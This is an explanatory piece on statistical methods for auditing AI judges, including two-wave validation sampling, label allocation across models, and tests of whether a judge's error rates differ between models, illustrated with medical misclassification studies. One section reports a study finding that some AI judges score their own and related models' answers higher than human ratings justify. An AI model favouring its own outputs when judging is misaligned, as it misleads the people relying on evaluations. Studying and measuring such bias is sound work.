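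The simulation closest to AI evaluation has errors only in the outcome and appears in the supplement to the preprint *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021). It has 10,000 records, 10% of them in the smaller group, and auditors check 400. The outcome occurs in 30% of the larger group and 37% of the smaller one. The table shows each design's efficiency, which is the optimal design's variance divided by that design's own variance. Its error rates are for the larger group, and the smaller group's records were slightly more likely to be flagged.

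| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Simple random | Balanced by verdict | Balanced by group and verdict | Two-wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 24% | 30% | 74% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 28% | 33% | 75% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 29% | 24% | 72% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 36% | 31% | 102% | 91% |

The two-wave design does not require the true rates in advance, and estimating them lowers efficiency by at most 14% relative to the optimal design. In the last row, the recorded outcome is uninformative (J is zero), and equal cells do as well as the optimal design. The 102% is simulation noise. When the recorded group also contained errors, the two-wave design's variance was up to 43% lower than with equal cells and up to 83% lower than with random sampling.

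An AI evaluator would gain less than these figures suggest. Random sampling does badly mainly because the smaller group has a tenth of the records, so it gets only about 40 of the 400 labels. Balancing by verdict alone does not fix this. AI evaluators usually have the same number of outputs from each model. With groups of equal size, the first row's rates, and error rates allowed to differ freely between groups, random sampling would give only about 10% more variance than the best split.

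The optimal design beats equal cells largely because the analysis assumes that being flagged multiplies the odds that a record is a true case by the same factor in both groups. The difference in log odds between the groups is then the same among flagged and unflagged records, so the auditors can estimate it from flagged records alone, where each label is more informative. In the first row's setting, checking 200 flagged records from each group would give a standard error of 0.114, almost exactly what the optimal design achieved. Without the assumption, the standard error cannot fall below about 0.139, and equal cells come within 1% of that.

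The assumption is reasonable for a judge that is simply stricter with one model than with another. In the audit, a flag multiplies the odds of failure by 129 for Model A and by 148 for Model B, which is close enough to use the assumption. It is a poor fit when the judge is also worse at recognising one model's failures, as in Fiedler's biology questions. An evaluator looking for differences in judge error should not build this assumption into the analysis.

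Lotspeich and colleagues also tested what happens when the planning model is wrong. They added a patient characteristic that changed how the errors differed between the groups, and left this interaction out when choosing the split. A similar interaction might arise if an AI judge were too strict with one model only on medical prompts. The two-wave design kept at least 91% of the optimal design's efficiency in every setting. The final analysis included the interaction, so the test doesn't show how well the estimate holds up when the analysis is also wrong.

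### The Nashville clinic

Because the clinic in Nashville had validated all its records, the researchers could compare the results of partial audits with those from the fully validated records. They asked whether patients who had not taken HIV drugs before joining the clinic had different odds of an AIDS-defining illness within a year of starting treatment. The database covered 2,012 patients and recorded such an illness in 8% of them.

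The errors resemble those of the judge in the audit. About 63% of the recorded illnesses were wrong, a precision of about 37%, and the database missed the illness in about 1% of the other patients. Lotspeich and colleagues call the 63% a false positive rate, but the other figures fit only if it is a share of the recorded illnesses. The log odds ratio was −0.31 in the unvalidated data and 0.03, or practically no difference, in the validated data.

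| Audit of 200 records | Flagged records checked | Unflagged records checked | Standard error of the log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 16 | 184 | 0.996 |
| Balanced by verdict | 100 | 100 | 0.394 |
| Balanced by group and verdict | 94 | 106 | 0.396 |
| Two-wave | 137 | 64 | 0.368 |
| All 2,012 records validated | – | – | 0.260 |

The counts are averages over 1,000 simulated audits. Random sampling found so few cases that the analysis failed in 118 audits. Balancing by verdict achieved most of the possible gain, and learning from a first wave reduced the variance by a further 13%. The two-wave design also failed in 40 audits because the search found no usable split. This happened when the first wave left some combination of recorded and true values empty, for instance when it contained no missed cases.

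The researchers then planned a real audit of 500 tuberculosis cases from five countries, grouped into 20 cells by country, recorded outcome and recorded diagnosis. They did not want to rely entirely on an earlier audit of only 40 cases, so they decided to use it to choose the first 250 records and then redesign the second half using the new results.

AI evaluators can do the same with labels from an earlier model. Using these labels only to choose which outputs the experts read causes no bias, even if the judge's errors differ between the two models, because the verdict-weighted estimate is valid for any split fixed before the new labelling starts.

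### Two rounds for Models A and B

In the audit with 800 labels, a two-round design would start with 100 labels in each of the four cells. The evaluator then estimates precision and missed-failure share for each model, calculates the best split of all 800 labels, and assigns the remaining 400 to get as close to that split as possible. The final estimate uses the labels from both rounds.

The difficulty is again that missed failures are rare. For each model, there is about a two-thirds chance that a first round of 100 unflagged outputs contains no missed failures, and an 88% chance that this happens for at least one model. The estimated standard deviation in that cell is then zero, so the Neyman formula gives the cell no further labels, even though it contains more than 9,500 outputs.

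Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, studies this problem for experiments with a treatment group and a control group. He proves that the worst-case loss from inserting pilot estimates directly into the Neyman formula is unbounded, however large the pilot. In simulations based on four field experiments, the average loss with a pilot of 30 was infinite in six of nine cases, because the formula sometimes gave a group no observations. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, likewise find that the formula can do worse than equal shares after a small pilot, particularly when the groups are similarly variable or the outcomes have heavy tails. Labels that are "failure" for only one output in 240 are an extreme case of heavy tails.

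Yamin calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and applies the Neyman formula to the midpoints. If the intervals run from 0.20 to 0.40 and from 0.10 to 0.30, the first group gets 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60%, of the labels. After a small pilot, both intervals are wide and have similar midpoints, so the shares stay nearly equal.

A simpler fix that works in the audit is to add half a failure and half an acceptable output to each cell's counts. A cell with zero missed failures in 100 then gets a planning value of 0.5%, close to the true value of 0.42%.

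| Design with 800 labels | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Random labels, verdict-weighted estimate | 0.74 points |
| Labels as equal as possible across the four cells | 0.62 points |
| Two rounds, with half added to each count | 0.56 to 0.58 points |
| Best split, with known rates | 0.54 points |

The range for two rounds covers audits in which the first round finds at most one missed failure per model, which happens about seven times in eight. Pooling the rounds biases each model's estimate by only about 0.03 points, because when the first round finds no missed failures, the second adds fewer labels to correct that low figure. The bias nearly cancels in the difference between models.

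Lotspeich and colleagues spend half the budget on the first round, following McIsaac and Cook, who found that this balances good early estimates against freedom to adjust later. A third round brought no noticeable improvement. Yamin recommends a much smaller pilot, roughly the total budget to the power of two-thirds, which is 86 labels out of 800. His main analysis treats pilot observations as a loss because the final estimate does not use them. In the audit, a pilot of that size would include about 22 unflagged outputs per model, with less than a one in ten chance of including a missed failure in Model A. Half the budget is the better choice when failures are rare and the final estimate uses every label.

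### Several challengers and one baseline

Companies often compare several candidate models with the one they already use. A label on the current model improves all of these comparisons, rather than only one as a label on a candidate would.

Suppose there are K challengers with m labels each, the baseline has b labels, and one label has the same variance v on every model. Each comparison has variance v/m + v/b. One more label on the baseline lowers all K variances by about v/b², and one more on a challenger lowers a single variance by about v/m². The best split makes the two gains equal, so K/b² = 1/m² and

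baseline labels = √K × labels per challenger.

*Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, a review of trial methods, credits this rule to Charles Dunnett. With nine challengers and 1,200 labels, the rule gives the baseline 300 labels and each challenger 100. The gain over equal shares grows with the number of challengers, but comparisons among the challengers become less precise.

| Challengers | Baseline labels per challenger label | Variance against the baseline, compared with equal shares | Variance between two challengers, compared with equal shares |
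|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | −3% | +14% |
| 4 | 2 | −10% | +20% |
| 9 | 3 | −20% | +20% |
| 16 | 4 | −26% | +18% |

With two challengers, the rule hardly matters. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* uses the example of a cholesterol trial with 92 patients, two treatments and a control group. The rule would put 38 patients in the control group and 27 in each treatment group, instead of about 31 in all three, and would reduce the variance of each comparison by only 3%.

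If all pairs of models matter equally and the variances are equal, equal shares are best because each model takes part in the same number of comparisons. Most evaluations fall between this case and one where candidates are compared only with the current model, since a company making those comparisons will also want to choose among the candidates. *Treatment selection in multi-arm multi-stage designs* makes this point about trials that select the most promising treatments partway through. Such trials implicitly compare the treatments with each other, so it may be more efficient to give the treatments more patients than the square-root rule does.

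*Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder* states that the rule also requires equal variances. When variances differ, each challenger should get labels in proportion to its sum of weighted spreads, and the baseline in proportion to √K times its own sum. If Model A is the baseline and four challengers resemble Model B, A gets 2 × 0.0834 / 0.0703, or about 2.4, times as many labels as each challenger. When all pairwise comparisons matter, the factor √K disappears. Both splits minimise the average variance of their comparisons. The software that Grayling and Wason (2020) describe in *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* can minimise the largest variance instead, but for yes-or-no outcomes the user must first assume a rate for every group.

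All the comparisons depend on the same baseline labels. If the baseline sample happens to contain too many failures, every challenger looks better than it is. With equal shares and equal variances, the errors in any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. Under the square-root rule with nine challengers, the correlation falls to 0.25, which is another reason to give the baseline more labels.

### How much informed allocation gains on exam questions

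The audit's large gains depend on failures being rare and concentrated among flagged outputs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, measured the gains on ordinary benchmarks, where wrong answers are more common. They estimated one model's accuracy without using a judge. A smaller, cheaper model answered each question ten times, and they sorted the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of its answers varied. Questions on which all ten answers agreed formed one group.

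Each group then gets labels in proportion to

number of questions × (√(p × (1 − p)) + 0.75),

where p is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation of the larger model's errors. The constant prevents a group from getting almost no labels when the small model is confident. It also keeps the allocation cautious. The square root is at most 0.5, so no group's questions are sampled at more than 1.25 / 0.75, or about 1.7 times, the rate of another's.

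They compared this rule with four others on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of exam questions, for budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

| How the five groups share the labels | Average squared error, compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 91.4% |
| Equally | 90.9% |
| In proportion to the square root of size | 86.3% |
| By the approximate Neyman rule | 83.7% |
| By the exact Neyman rule, with known standard deviations | 82.8% |

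Sorting the questions into groups reduced the error by about 9%, and allocating the labels by the approximate rule reduced it by another 8%. Knowing the true standard deviations would have reduced it by only about 1% more. Smaller differences in the table may be noise. With 100 labels, for instance, the approximate rule did better than the exact one (80.7% versus 85.7%), although the exact rule is the best possible for these groups. Across four benchmarks, the approximate rule needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30.

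These savings are worthwhile but much smaller than the 46% that sampling by verdict saved in the audit. A program can check the answers in all four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues leave open-ended outputs, the usual reason for needing a judge, to future work.

### When equal shares are enough

Equal shares between models are usually a good default. For two groups, Yamin finds that equal shares have 4% more variance than the best split if one standard deviation is 50% larger than the other, and 11% more if it is twice as large. The variance can never be more than double the minimum. If items are chosen for labeling at random, equal shares add only 13% to the variance even when one model fails 10% of the time and the other 2%. The case for equal shares is strongest when every pair of models matters, when the experts can meet only once, or when the budget is too small for a first round to find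 any missed failures.

Splitting labels equally between verdicts is harder to justify when failures are rare. In the audit, an equal split raises the variance by about 31% because it puts too many labels on the few flagged outputs. An evaluator without a first round of labels can still label the same number of outputs from each model and use rough planning values to split those labels between verdicts.

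## Testing whether error rates differ in an HIV cohort study

Once experts have labelled some outputs of two models, the evaluator can test whether the judge's error rates differ between them. Medical researchers have tested a fallible diagnosis in the same way, and their data also show how much a wrong assumption can distort the results. The HIV Epidemiology Research Study enrolled 1,310 women in four US cities between 1993 and 1995, 871 of them with HIV and the others at risk of it. At visits every six months, clinicians looked for signs of bacterial vaginosis, a common vaginal condition, and a laboratory tested for it with a more reliable staining method. The clinical diagnosis corresponds to the judge's verdict, the laboratory result to the expert label, and a group of patients to an AI model. Because many women had both diagnoses at every visit, researchers could set most laboratory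 results aside, use the rest to correct the clinical diagnoses, and check the corrected results against the full set of laboratory results.

### Which patients the clinicians misjudged

*Accuracy of Clinical Diagnosis of Bacterial Vaginosis* (Gallo, Jamieson and colleagues, 2011) put the clinical method's sensitivity at 60% and its specificity at 90% over 9,140 visits, with wide differences between study sites. *Validation Data-Based Adjustments for Outcome Misclassification in Logistic Regression* (Lyles, Tang and colleagues, 2011) used the same cohort to show that error rates can depend on patients' characteristics and that a correction has to allow for this. *Analysis of Data with Complex Misclassification in Response or Predictor Variables* (Tang, 2012) extended the method to repeated visits and compared the first and fourth visits of 870 women.

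| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of HIV through injecting drugs | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| At risk of HIV through sexual contact | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| HIV-negative | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| HIV-positive | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| First visit | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Fourth visit | 0.42 | 0.94 |

(The 0.42 is probably too low. At the fourth visit 40.9% of the women had the condition and clinicians diagnosed it in 25.2%, which with a specificity of 0.94 implies a sensitivity of about 0.53.)

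In each pair, the group with the higher sensitivity has the lower specificity. Clinicians were readier to diagnose the condition in women who injected drugs, but they were not more accurate. The odds of a clinical diagnosis were about twice as high in that group as in the sexual-contact group, whether or not the women had the condition. An AI judge that is stricter with one model than with another would produce the same pattern.

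Gallo and colleagues found no difference in diagnosis between women with and without HIV, while Tang estimated that clinicians were less likely to diagnose the condition in women with HIV (p = 0.02). Tang's model adjusted for age, race, risk group and visit but not for study site, so differences between sites may explain some of the gap.

Doctors call this kind of variation a spectrum effect. In 2008 Elie and Coste proposed studying it with separate regressions for sensitivity and specificity, using data on 1,781 women who had a cervical smear. It can also happen with AI models, even if the judge does not know which model wrote an output. If one model's failures are mostly arithmetic slips and another's are mostly subtle omissions, a judge that is good at arithmetic will have a higher sensitivity on the first model's outputs. The cause of the variation makes no difference when correcting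 the two failure rates, but it matters if the evaluator wants to reuse the error rates on a different mix of prompts.

### What each correction did to the odds ratios

Tang kept the laboratory result from the first visit for 100 randomly chosen women and from the fourth visit for another 100. That left 200 laboratory results for 1,740 visits. The table gives odds ratios for having the condition, adjusted for the other characteristics, with 95% intervals.

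| Analysis | Injecting drugs vs sexual contact | HIV-positive vs negative | Black vs other women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results for everyone | 1.63 (1.23–2.13) | 1.04 (0.78–1.38) | 2.53 (1.90–3.37) |
| Clinical diagnoses, uncorrected | 2.79 (2.03–3.84) | 0.70 (0.51–0.97) | 3.01 (2.16–4.19) |
| Corrected, assuming equal error | 3.81 (2.26–6.41) | 0.64 (0.39–1.05) | 4.39 (2.51–7.68) |
| Corrected, allowing differential error | 1.58 (0.69–3.61) | 1.30 (0.60–2.82) | 2.54 (1.15–5.60) |

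For all three characteristics, correcting as if error rates were equal gave an estimate further from the laboratory result than not correcting. Like the shared correction in Fiedler's biology questions, it magnified the excess diagnoses among women who injected drugs instead of removing them.

Allowing the error rates to differ removed most of the bias but raised the standard error of the log odds ratio for risk group to 0.42, compared with 0.27 under equal error and 0.14 with laboratory results for everyone. With 200 labels, the correction replaced a precise but wrong estimate with one too uncertain to establish the right answer. When Tang also allowed a woman's misdiagnoses at the two visits to be related, the estimated odds ratio was 1.68 and the interval narrowed to 0.99–2.83.

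A likelihood-ratio test rejected equal error (chi-square 47.2, p < 0.0001). Tang then repeated the analysis on 706 women over four visits, with one laboratory result for each of 240 women. The odds ratio for risk group was 1.98 from the full laboratory results, 3.08 without correction, 4.48 with the correction that assumes equal error, and 1.95 with the correction that allows error to differ.

Tang, Lyles and colleagues (2013), in *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data*, found the same order in a harder problem, the link between bacterial vaginosis and another infection that clinicians also misdiagnosed. With accurate tests for all 916 women, the odds ratio was 3.13. It was 4.65 without correction, 4.84 with a correction that assumed equal error, and 3.24 with the most general model of the errors. The corrections used accurate results for only 229 of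 the women.

### Comparing flags within each true class

The test of equal judge error has two null hypotheses:

- The judge's sensitivity is the same on both models.
- The judge's specificity is the same on both models.

The evaluator tests the first by comparing the judge's flag rates on the two models' failures, and the second by comparing its flag rates on their acceptable outputs.

Suppose experts label 250 random outputs from each of two models and find 50 failures in each sample. (Had they drawn the outputs by verdict, the counts would need weights first.)

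| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 30 of 50 (60%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Acceptable outputs flagged | 12 of 200 (6%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

The judge flags 16.8% of A's outputs and 25.2% of B's, although both samples contain exactly 20% failures.

The score test divides the observed difference by its standard error, which is calculated as if the null hypothesis were true. The judge flagged 69 of the 100 failures overall, so the standard error of the difference in sensitivity is √(0.69 × 0.31 × (1/50 + 1/50)), or 0.0925. The observed difference of 0.18 is 1.95 standard errors, which gives p = 0.052. For specificity, the difference is 0.06 and its standard error is 0.0286, so the difference is 2.10 standard errors and p = 0.036.

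Fisher's exact test needs no standard error. The evaluator treats the totals as fixed, with 69 of the 100 failures flagged and 50 of the 100 coming from each model. If the judge is equally likely to flag a failure from either model, the 69 flags are a random draw from the 100 failures, and the evaluator can calculate the probability of every possible split between A and B. Splits at least as uneven as 30 to 39 have a total probability of 0.083. The same calculation for the acceptable outputs gives 0.053. Fisher's test keeps the false alarm rate within the chosen level even in tiny samples, where the score test's approximation can fail, but it misses more real differences than the score test does.

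Requiring p < 0.025 from each of two tests is a simple way to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%. Neither error rate differs significantly between the two models at that threshold under either test, but this does not show that the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

### Testing both error rates at once

A regression can combine the evidence. It predicts whether the judge flags an output from the expert label, the model and their interaction:

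log odds of a flag = a + b × failure + c × model B + d × failure × model B,

where "failure" is 1 for failures and 0 for acceptable outputs, and "model B" is 1 for B's outputs and 0 for A's. Among acceptable outputs, moving from A to B changes the log odds by c. Among failures, it changes them by c + d. Specificity is therefore equal when c is zero, and sensitivity is equal when c + d is zero. Both are equal only if c and d are both zero.

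The evaluator fits the regression twice, once in full and once without the last two terms, and doubles the difference in log-likelihood. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the result exceeds 5.99 only about 5% of the time in large samples. Here it is 8.30 (p = 0.016), the sum of 3.83 from the failures and 4.47 from the acceptable outputs. Each difference is borderline on its own, but together they are fairly strong evidence that the judge's error rates differ between the models.

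| Hypothesis tested | p |
|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity and equal specificity (c = d = 0) | 0.016 |
| No shift in strictness, assuming no interaction (c = 0, d left out) | 0.004 |
| No interaction (d = 0) | 0.86 |
| Equal J | 0.21 |

The interaction is the wrong coefficient for testing whether error rates differ between groups, though many researchers use it. In this example, coming from B multiplies the odds of a flag by 2.4 among failures and by 2.1 among acceptable outputs. Both error rates differ, yet the interaction, d, is almost zero and far from significant. A test on J also misses the difference, as it did in some of Fiedler's comparisons.

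The test in the second row has the smallest p-value because it assumes that the judge is simply stricter with one model, which happens to fit these counts. Lotspeich and colleagues' analysis and Tang's analysis of five patient characteristics made the same assumption. If the judge instead flagged fewer of B's failures and more of its acceptable outputs, the two effects would shift c in opposite directions, and this test could miss a difference that the joint test would detect.

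Tang used the joint test to compare the first and fourth visits of 565 black women, with the visit as the group, and obtained a chi-square of 12.5 on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.002). The estimated sensitivity of clinical diagnosis fell from 0.68 to 0.45, for reasons nobody established, while specificity barely changed. According to the clinical diagnoses, the odds of having the condition were 2.31 times as high at the first visit as at the fourth. According to the laboratory results, they were 1.17 times as high, with an interval that included no change. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from clinicians missing a larger share of cases. An AI company could likewise mistake worse detection for a better model if its judge missed a larger share of a new model's failures than of the old one's.

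The regression extends easily to nine models. The joint test then has 16 coefficients instead of two, and a significant result shows only that at least one model differs. The evaluator can add each prompt's topic to the regression to check whether the kind of question explains a difference between models. If the models answered the same prompts, their outputs are not independent, and the regression should account for that, for example with a random effect for each prompt.

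A non-significant result from the joint test still doesn't prove that the errors are equal. Tang and colleagues studied an alternative to testing, which is to fit several models of the errors and keep the one that best balances fit and simplicity. In their simulations, this picked the correct model 85% to 96% of the time. But when the errors were equal, the most general model's estimates were at most about 8% more variable than those of the equal-error model, so they suggest that it may often be wiser to use the general model from the start. The loss of precision was larger in Tang's two-visit analysis, but I still expect most evaluators to prefer a wide interval to the equal-error answer there.

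### When expert mistakes look like judge error

All these tests assume the expert labels are correct. If the experts make mistakes, a judge that treats two models identically can appear to treat them differently. Biesheuvel and colleagues raised this problem in 2007 for comparisons of a medical test's accuracy between groups of patients.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 on both models. One model fails 2% of the time and the other 10%. The experts catch every real failure but wrongly call 1% of acceptable outputs failures, and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. For 10,000 outputs from each model:

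| | Model failing 2% | Model failing 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 200 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable outputs that experts call failures | 98 | 90 |
| Real failures flagged | 160 | 800 |
| Mistaken failures flagged | 3 | 3 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 163 / 298 = 0.55 | 803 / 1,090 = 0.74 |

The experts labelled some good outputs as failures. The judge correctly passes nearly all of these, but each pass counts as a missed failure. The two models have about the same number of mislabelled outputs, which make up a third of the better model's labelled failures and only 8% of the other's. The judge therefore seems to miss a larger share of failures on the better model.

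With 50 labelled failures from each model, the score test would reject equal sensitivity about half the time. Collecting 50 failures from the better model would take about 1,700 random labels. The risk of a false rejection is greatest in large audits, because more labels shrink the standard error without removing the false difference.

Missing real failures does less harm than the opposite mistake when failures are rare. If the experts missed 5% of real failures, the judge's apparent false-positive rate would be 3.1% on the better model and 3.4% on the other, compared with a true rate of 3%. Errors in the laboratory test would also have mattered less in the HIV cohort, because the condition was common. At a prevalence of 45%, a 1% rate of false laboratory positives would lower an apparent sensitivity of 0.60 by less than one percentage point.

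The direction of the false difference depends on whether the experts and the judge make the same mistakes. If the judge had flagged every acceptable output that the experts wrongly called a failure, its apparent sensitivity would be 0.87 on the better model and 0.82 on the other. Shared mistakes like these can occur if the experts see the judge's verdict before they decide, or if the same misleading feature leads both to the same error.

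### What a second opinion can repair

Two experts can label each output independently, with a third settling disagreements. If each expert wrongly labels 1% of acceptable outputs as failures, and their mistakes are independent, the final label is wrong for about 0.03% of acceptable outputs. The judge's apparent sensitivity is then 0.79 on the better model and 0.80 on the other, so the false difference almost disappears.

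This step is necessary even when experts agree closely. In the example, two experts would agree on about 98% of acceptable outputs, but either expert's labels alone would still produce the gap between 0.55 and 0.74.

When failures are rare, a second expert can check only the outputs that the first called failures, which avoids doubling the work by labelling everything twice. In a random sample of 400 outputs from the better model, the second expert would check about 12 outputs, including 4 that the first wrongly called failures. The evaluator should mix these with outputs that the first expert passed, so that the second can't guess the first one's answer. This check won't recover failures that the first expert missed.

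Rechecking only the outputs where the expert and the judge disagree makes the judge look more accurate than it is, possibly by different amounts on different models. Any label that changes moves towards the judge's verdict, while mistakes that the expert and the judge share stay in the data.

Adding experts does not correct a mistake they all make. If the instructions wrongly treat a cautious refusal as a failure, every expert who follows them will mislabel responses from the model that refuses most often. Adjudication helps only if the disagreements lead someone to notice the error and rewrite the instructions.

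### Do judges favour their own models?

The best-known suspicion about AI judges is that they favour their own answers and those of related models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a regression. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts. Each model then scored all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people also scored each answer, and their average served as the expert label.

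The regression predicts a judge's score from the human score, the judge's general leniency and the quality being scored. Two further terms measure how much extra the judge gives to its own answers and to those of related models. Without the human scores, a judge's high marks for its own answers could reflect better answers rather than bias.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models, whose average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02, roughly the size of the bias, so the choice of judge could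 determine which ranked higher.

The results largely held up when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length, used other forms of regression or removed the weakest models. They used 90% intervals, so chance alone would produce about one false finding among nine judges, but chance would not explain a pattern that recurs across so many checks.

The regression has no interaction between human score and authorship, so it assumes that a judge gives the same bonus to its own good and bad answers. For an audit that counts failures, it matters more whether a judge overrates its own bad answers, and a dataset in which most answers score near the top contains little evidence on that.

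Errors in the human scores are a more serious concern. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only 0.28. A more expert team rescored 210 answers. On average, 91% of the original scores fell within the range of the experts' scores, but the rank correlation between the two teams' averages was only 0.33. Alpha and the rank correlation are low partly because few answers got poor scores.

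Noisy human scores can create false favouritism in the same way that expert mistakes created a false difference in sensitivity. If a judge writes better answers than other models and the human scores capture only part of the difference, the regression attributes the rest to bias:

false bias = (1 − reliability of the human scores) × true quality gap,

for a judge whose scores follow true quality exactly. An alpha of 0.28 for single raters implies a reliability of roughly 0.54 for the average of three. Nearly half of a true gap would then look like favouritism, or about 0.009 for a gap of 0.02.

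That could account for part of the bias found in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models, and of the negative bias in Llama 3 8B, one of the weakest. It does not explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, also favoured its own answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate the estimates. They found similar results when they replaced the human scores with those of judges from an unrelated family, although judges from different families can share preferences that people don't have. The evidence that some judges favour their own answers is therefore fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Subtracting the estimated bias from a judge's scores, as they propose, could also remove part of a better model's real lead.

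## Low power to detect missed failures, shown by a cervical screening trial

A test of equal sensitivity uses only true failures, so it has little power to detect a difference if the experts find few of them. Failures the judge missed are the hardest to find because they are scattered among thousands of acceptable outputs that it also passed. Cancer screening has the same problem. Nearly everyone who takes a screening test is healthy, and doctors rarely examine people whose result was negative.

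The Canadian Cervical Cancer Screening Trial compared two ways of finding high-grade precancerous changes in the cervix. The Pap test looks for abnormal cells, and the newer test looks for DNA from the human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. In the trial, 10,154 women aged 30 to 69 took both tests at one visit (Mayrand et al., 2007, *Human papillomavirus DNA versus Papanicolaou screening tests for cervical cancer*). Women who tested positive on either test, and a random sample of those who tested negative on both, had a close examination of the cervix and a biopsy. The biopsy corresponds to the expert label, and each screening test corresponds to a judge.

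| | HPV test | Pap test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.6% (84.2 to 100) | 55.4% (33.6 to 77.2) |
| Specificity | 94.1% (93.4 to 94.8) | 96.8% (96.3 to 97.3) |

These figures are adjusted because doctors examined only some of the women with negative tests. Although the trial was large, the 95% interval for the Pap test's sensitivity is 44 percentage points wide, compared with 1 point for its specificity. The sensitivity intervals are about as wide as they would be in a study of 20 women with the disease, and the specificity intervals are about as wide as they would be in a study of more than 4,000 women without it. The difference between the two sensitivities was still statistically significant (p = 0.01) because it was 39 percentage points.

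The two tests together had an estimated sensitivity of 100%, which implies that the biopsies found no disease in any woman negative on both. According to NEJM, 7.9% of the women needed a referral when doctors combined the tests, so more than 9,000 women were negative on both. The estimate of 100% depends on how many of those women the doctors examined.

### How many women one missed case represents

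Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for this kind of sampling in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented study of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. It is normal in 400, and 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. The correction scales the biopsy results in each group up to the whole group, which gives an estimated 100 × 50/75 = 66.7 caught cases and 400 × 5/40 = 50 missed ones. Compared with counting only the patients who had a biopsy, this lowers sensitivity from 91% to 57% and raises specificity from 58% to 91%. In *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a screening study in India, the correction also lowered sensitivity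 and raised specificity for every test.

The correction removes the bias, but the result depends heavily on a few patients. In the example, each missed case represents ten patients, and Cronin and Vickers show how the result changes if the 40 biopsies find fewer missed cases.

| Cancers found in 40 patients with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
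| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

An approximate formula for the standard error shows why:

standard error = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) × √[(1 − precision) / caught cases found + (1 − missed share) / missed cases found].

The 50 caught cases contribute 0.007 to the sum under the square root, and the 5 missed cases contribute 0.175, which is 96% of the variance. Biopsies for the other 25 patients with abnormal scans would therefore hardly reduce the variance.

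Real screening studies often use larger weights. In *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional*, a Swiss study, doctors took biopsies from 77% of the women who were positive on at least one test and 4% of those who were negative on both, so each missed case found in the second group would have represented 25 women. Richardson, El-Zein and colleagues (2015), in *HPV DNA Testing With Cytology Triage in Cervical Cancer Screening*, reused samples from the Canadian trial's Newfoundland site. Of the 271 HPV-negative women in their sample, only 16 had a confirmed diagnosis, and none of the 16 had high-grade disease. A single case among the 16 would have represented 17 women, more than the estimated 14 cases among the 261 HPV-positive women, and would have lowered the HPV test's estimated sensitivity from 100% to 45%.

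Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 people to see whether the number of biopsies or the number of missed cases matters more. They measured how well a test score separates sick from healthy people, on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. When 10% of people had a biopsy, mostly those with high scores, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 77% of the time. When 60% had a biopsy but almost nobody with a low score did, the intervals contained it only 67% of the time. When 10% had a biopsy, spread almost evenly over all scores, the figure was 93%. A study needs enough labels where the missed cases are. Without them, its estimate of sensitivity can be very weak even if the total number of labels is large.

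Two published examples show how the number of missed cases affects the stability of a sensitivity estimate. A study of 435 women found no missed cases and reported a sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. A heart study found 32 missed cases and reported a sensitivity of 65%. That estimate would have risen only to 68% with 25 missed cases and fallen only to 62% with 40.

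### One wrong label among the negatives

An expert's false alarm gets the same weight as a real missed case. *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening for women* (Petry, Menton and colleagues, 2003) analysed 7,908 women in Germany who had both an HPV test and a Pap smear. Doctors examined all 536 women who were positive on at least one test, plus a random 250 of those who were negative on both. The routine laboratory diagnosed high-grade disease in 86 of the 536 and 5 of the 250.

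Each of those 5 women represented about 29 others, which implied roughly 147 missed cases and a sensitivity of only 37% for the two tests together. But when independent pathologists reviewed all the tissue samples without knowing the earlier results, they found no disease in any of the 5 women and confirmed only 46 of the other 86 cases. With the reviewed diagnoses, the combined sensitivity was 100%.

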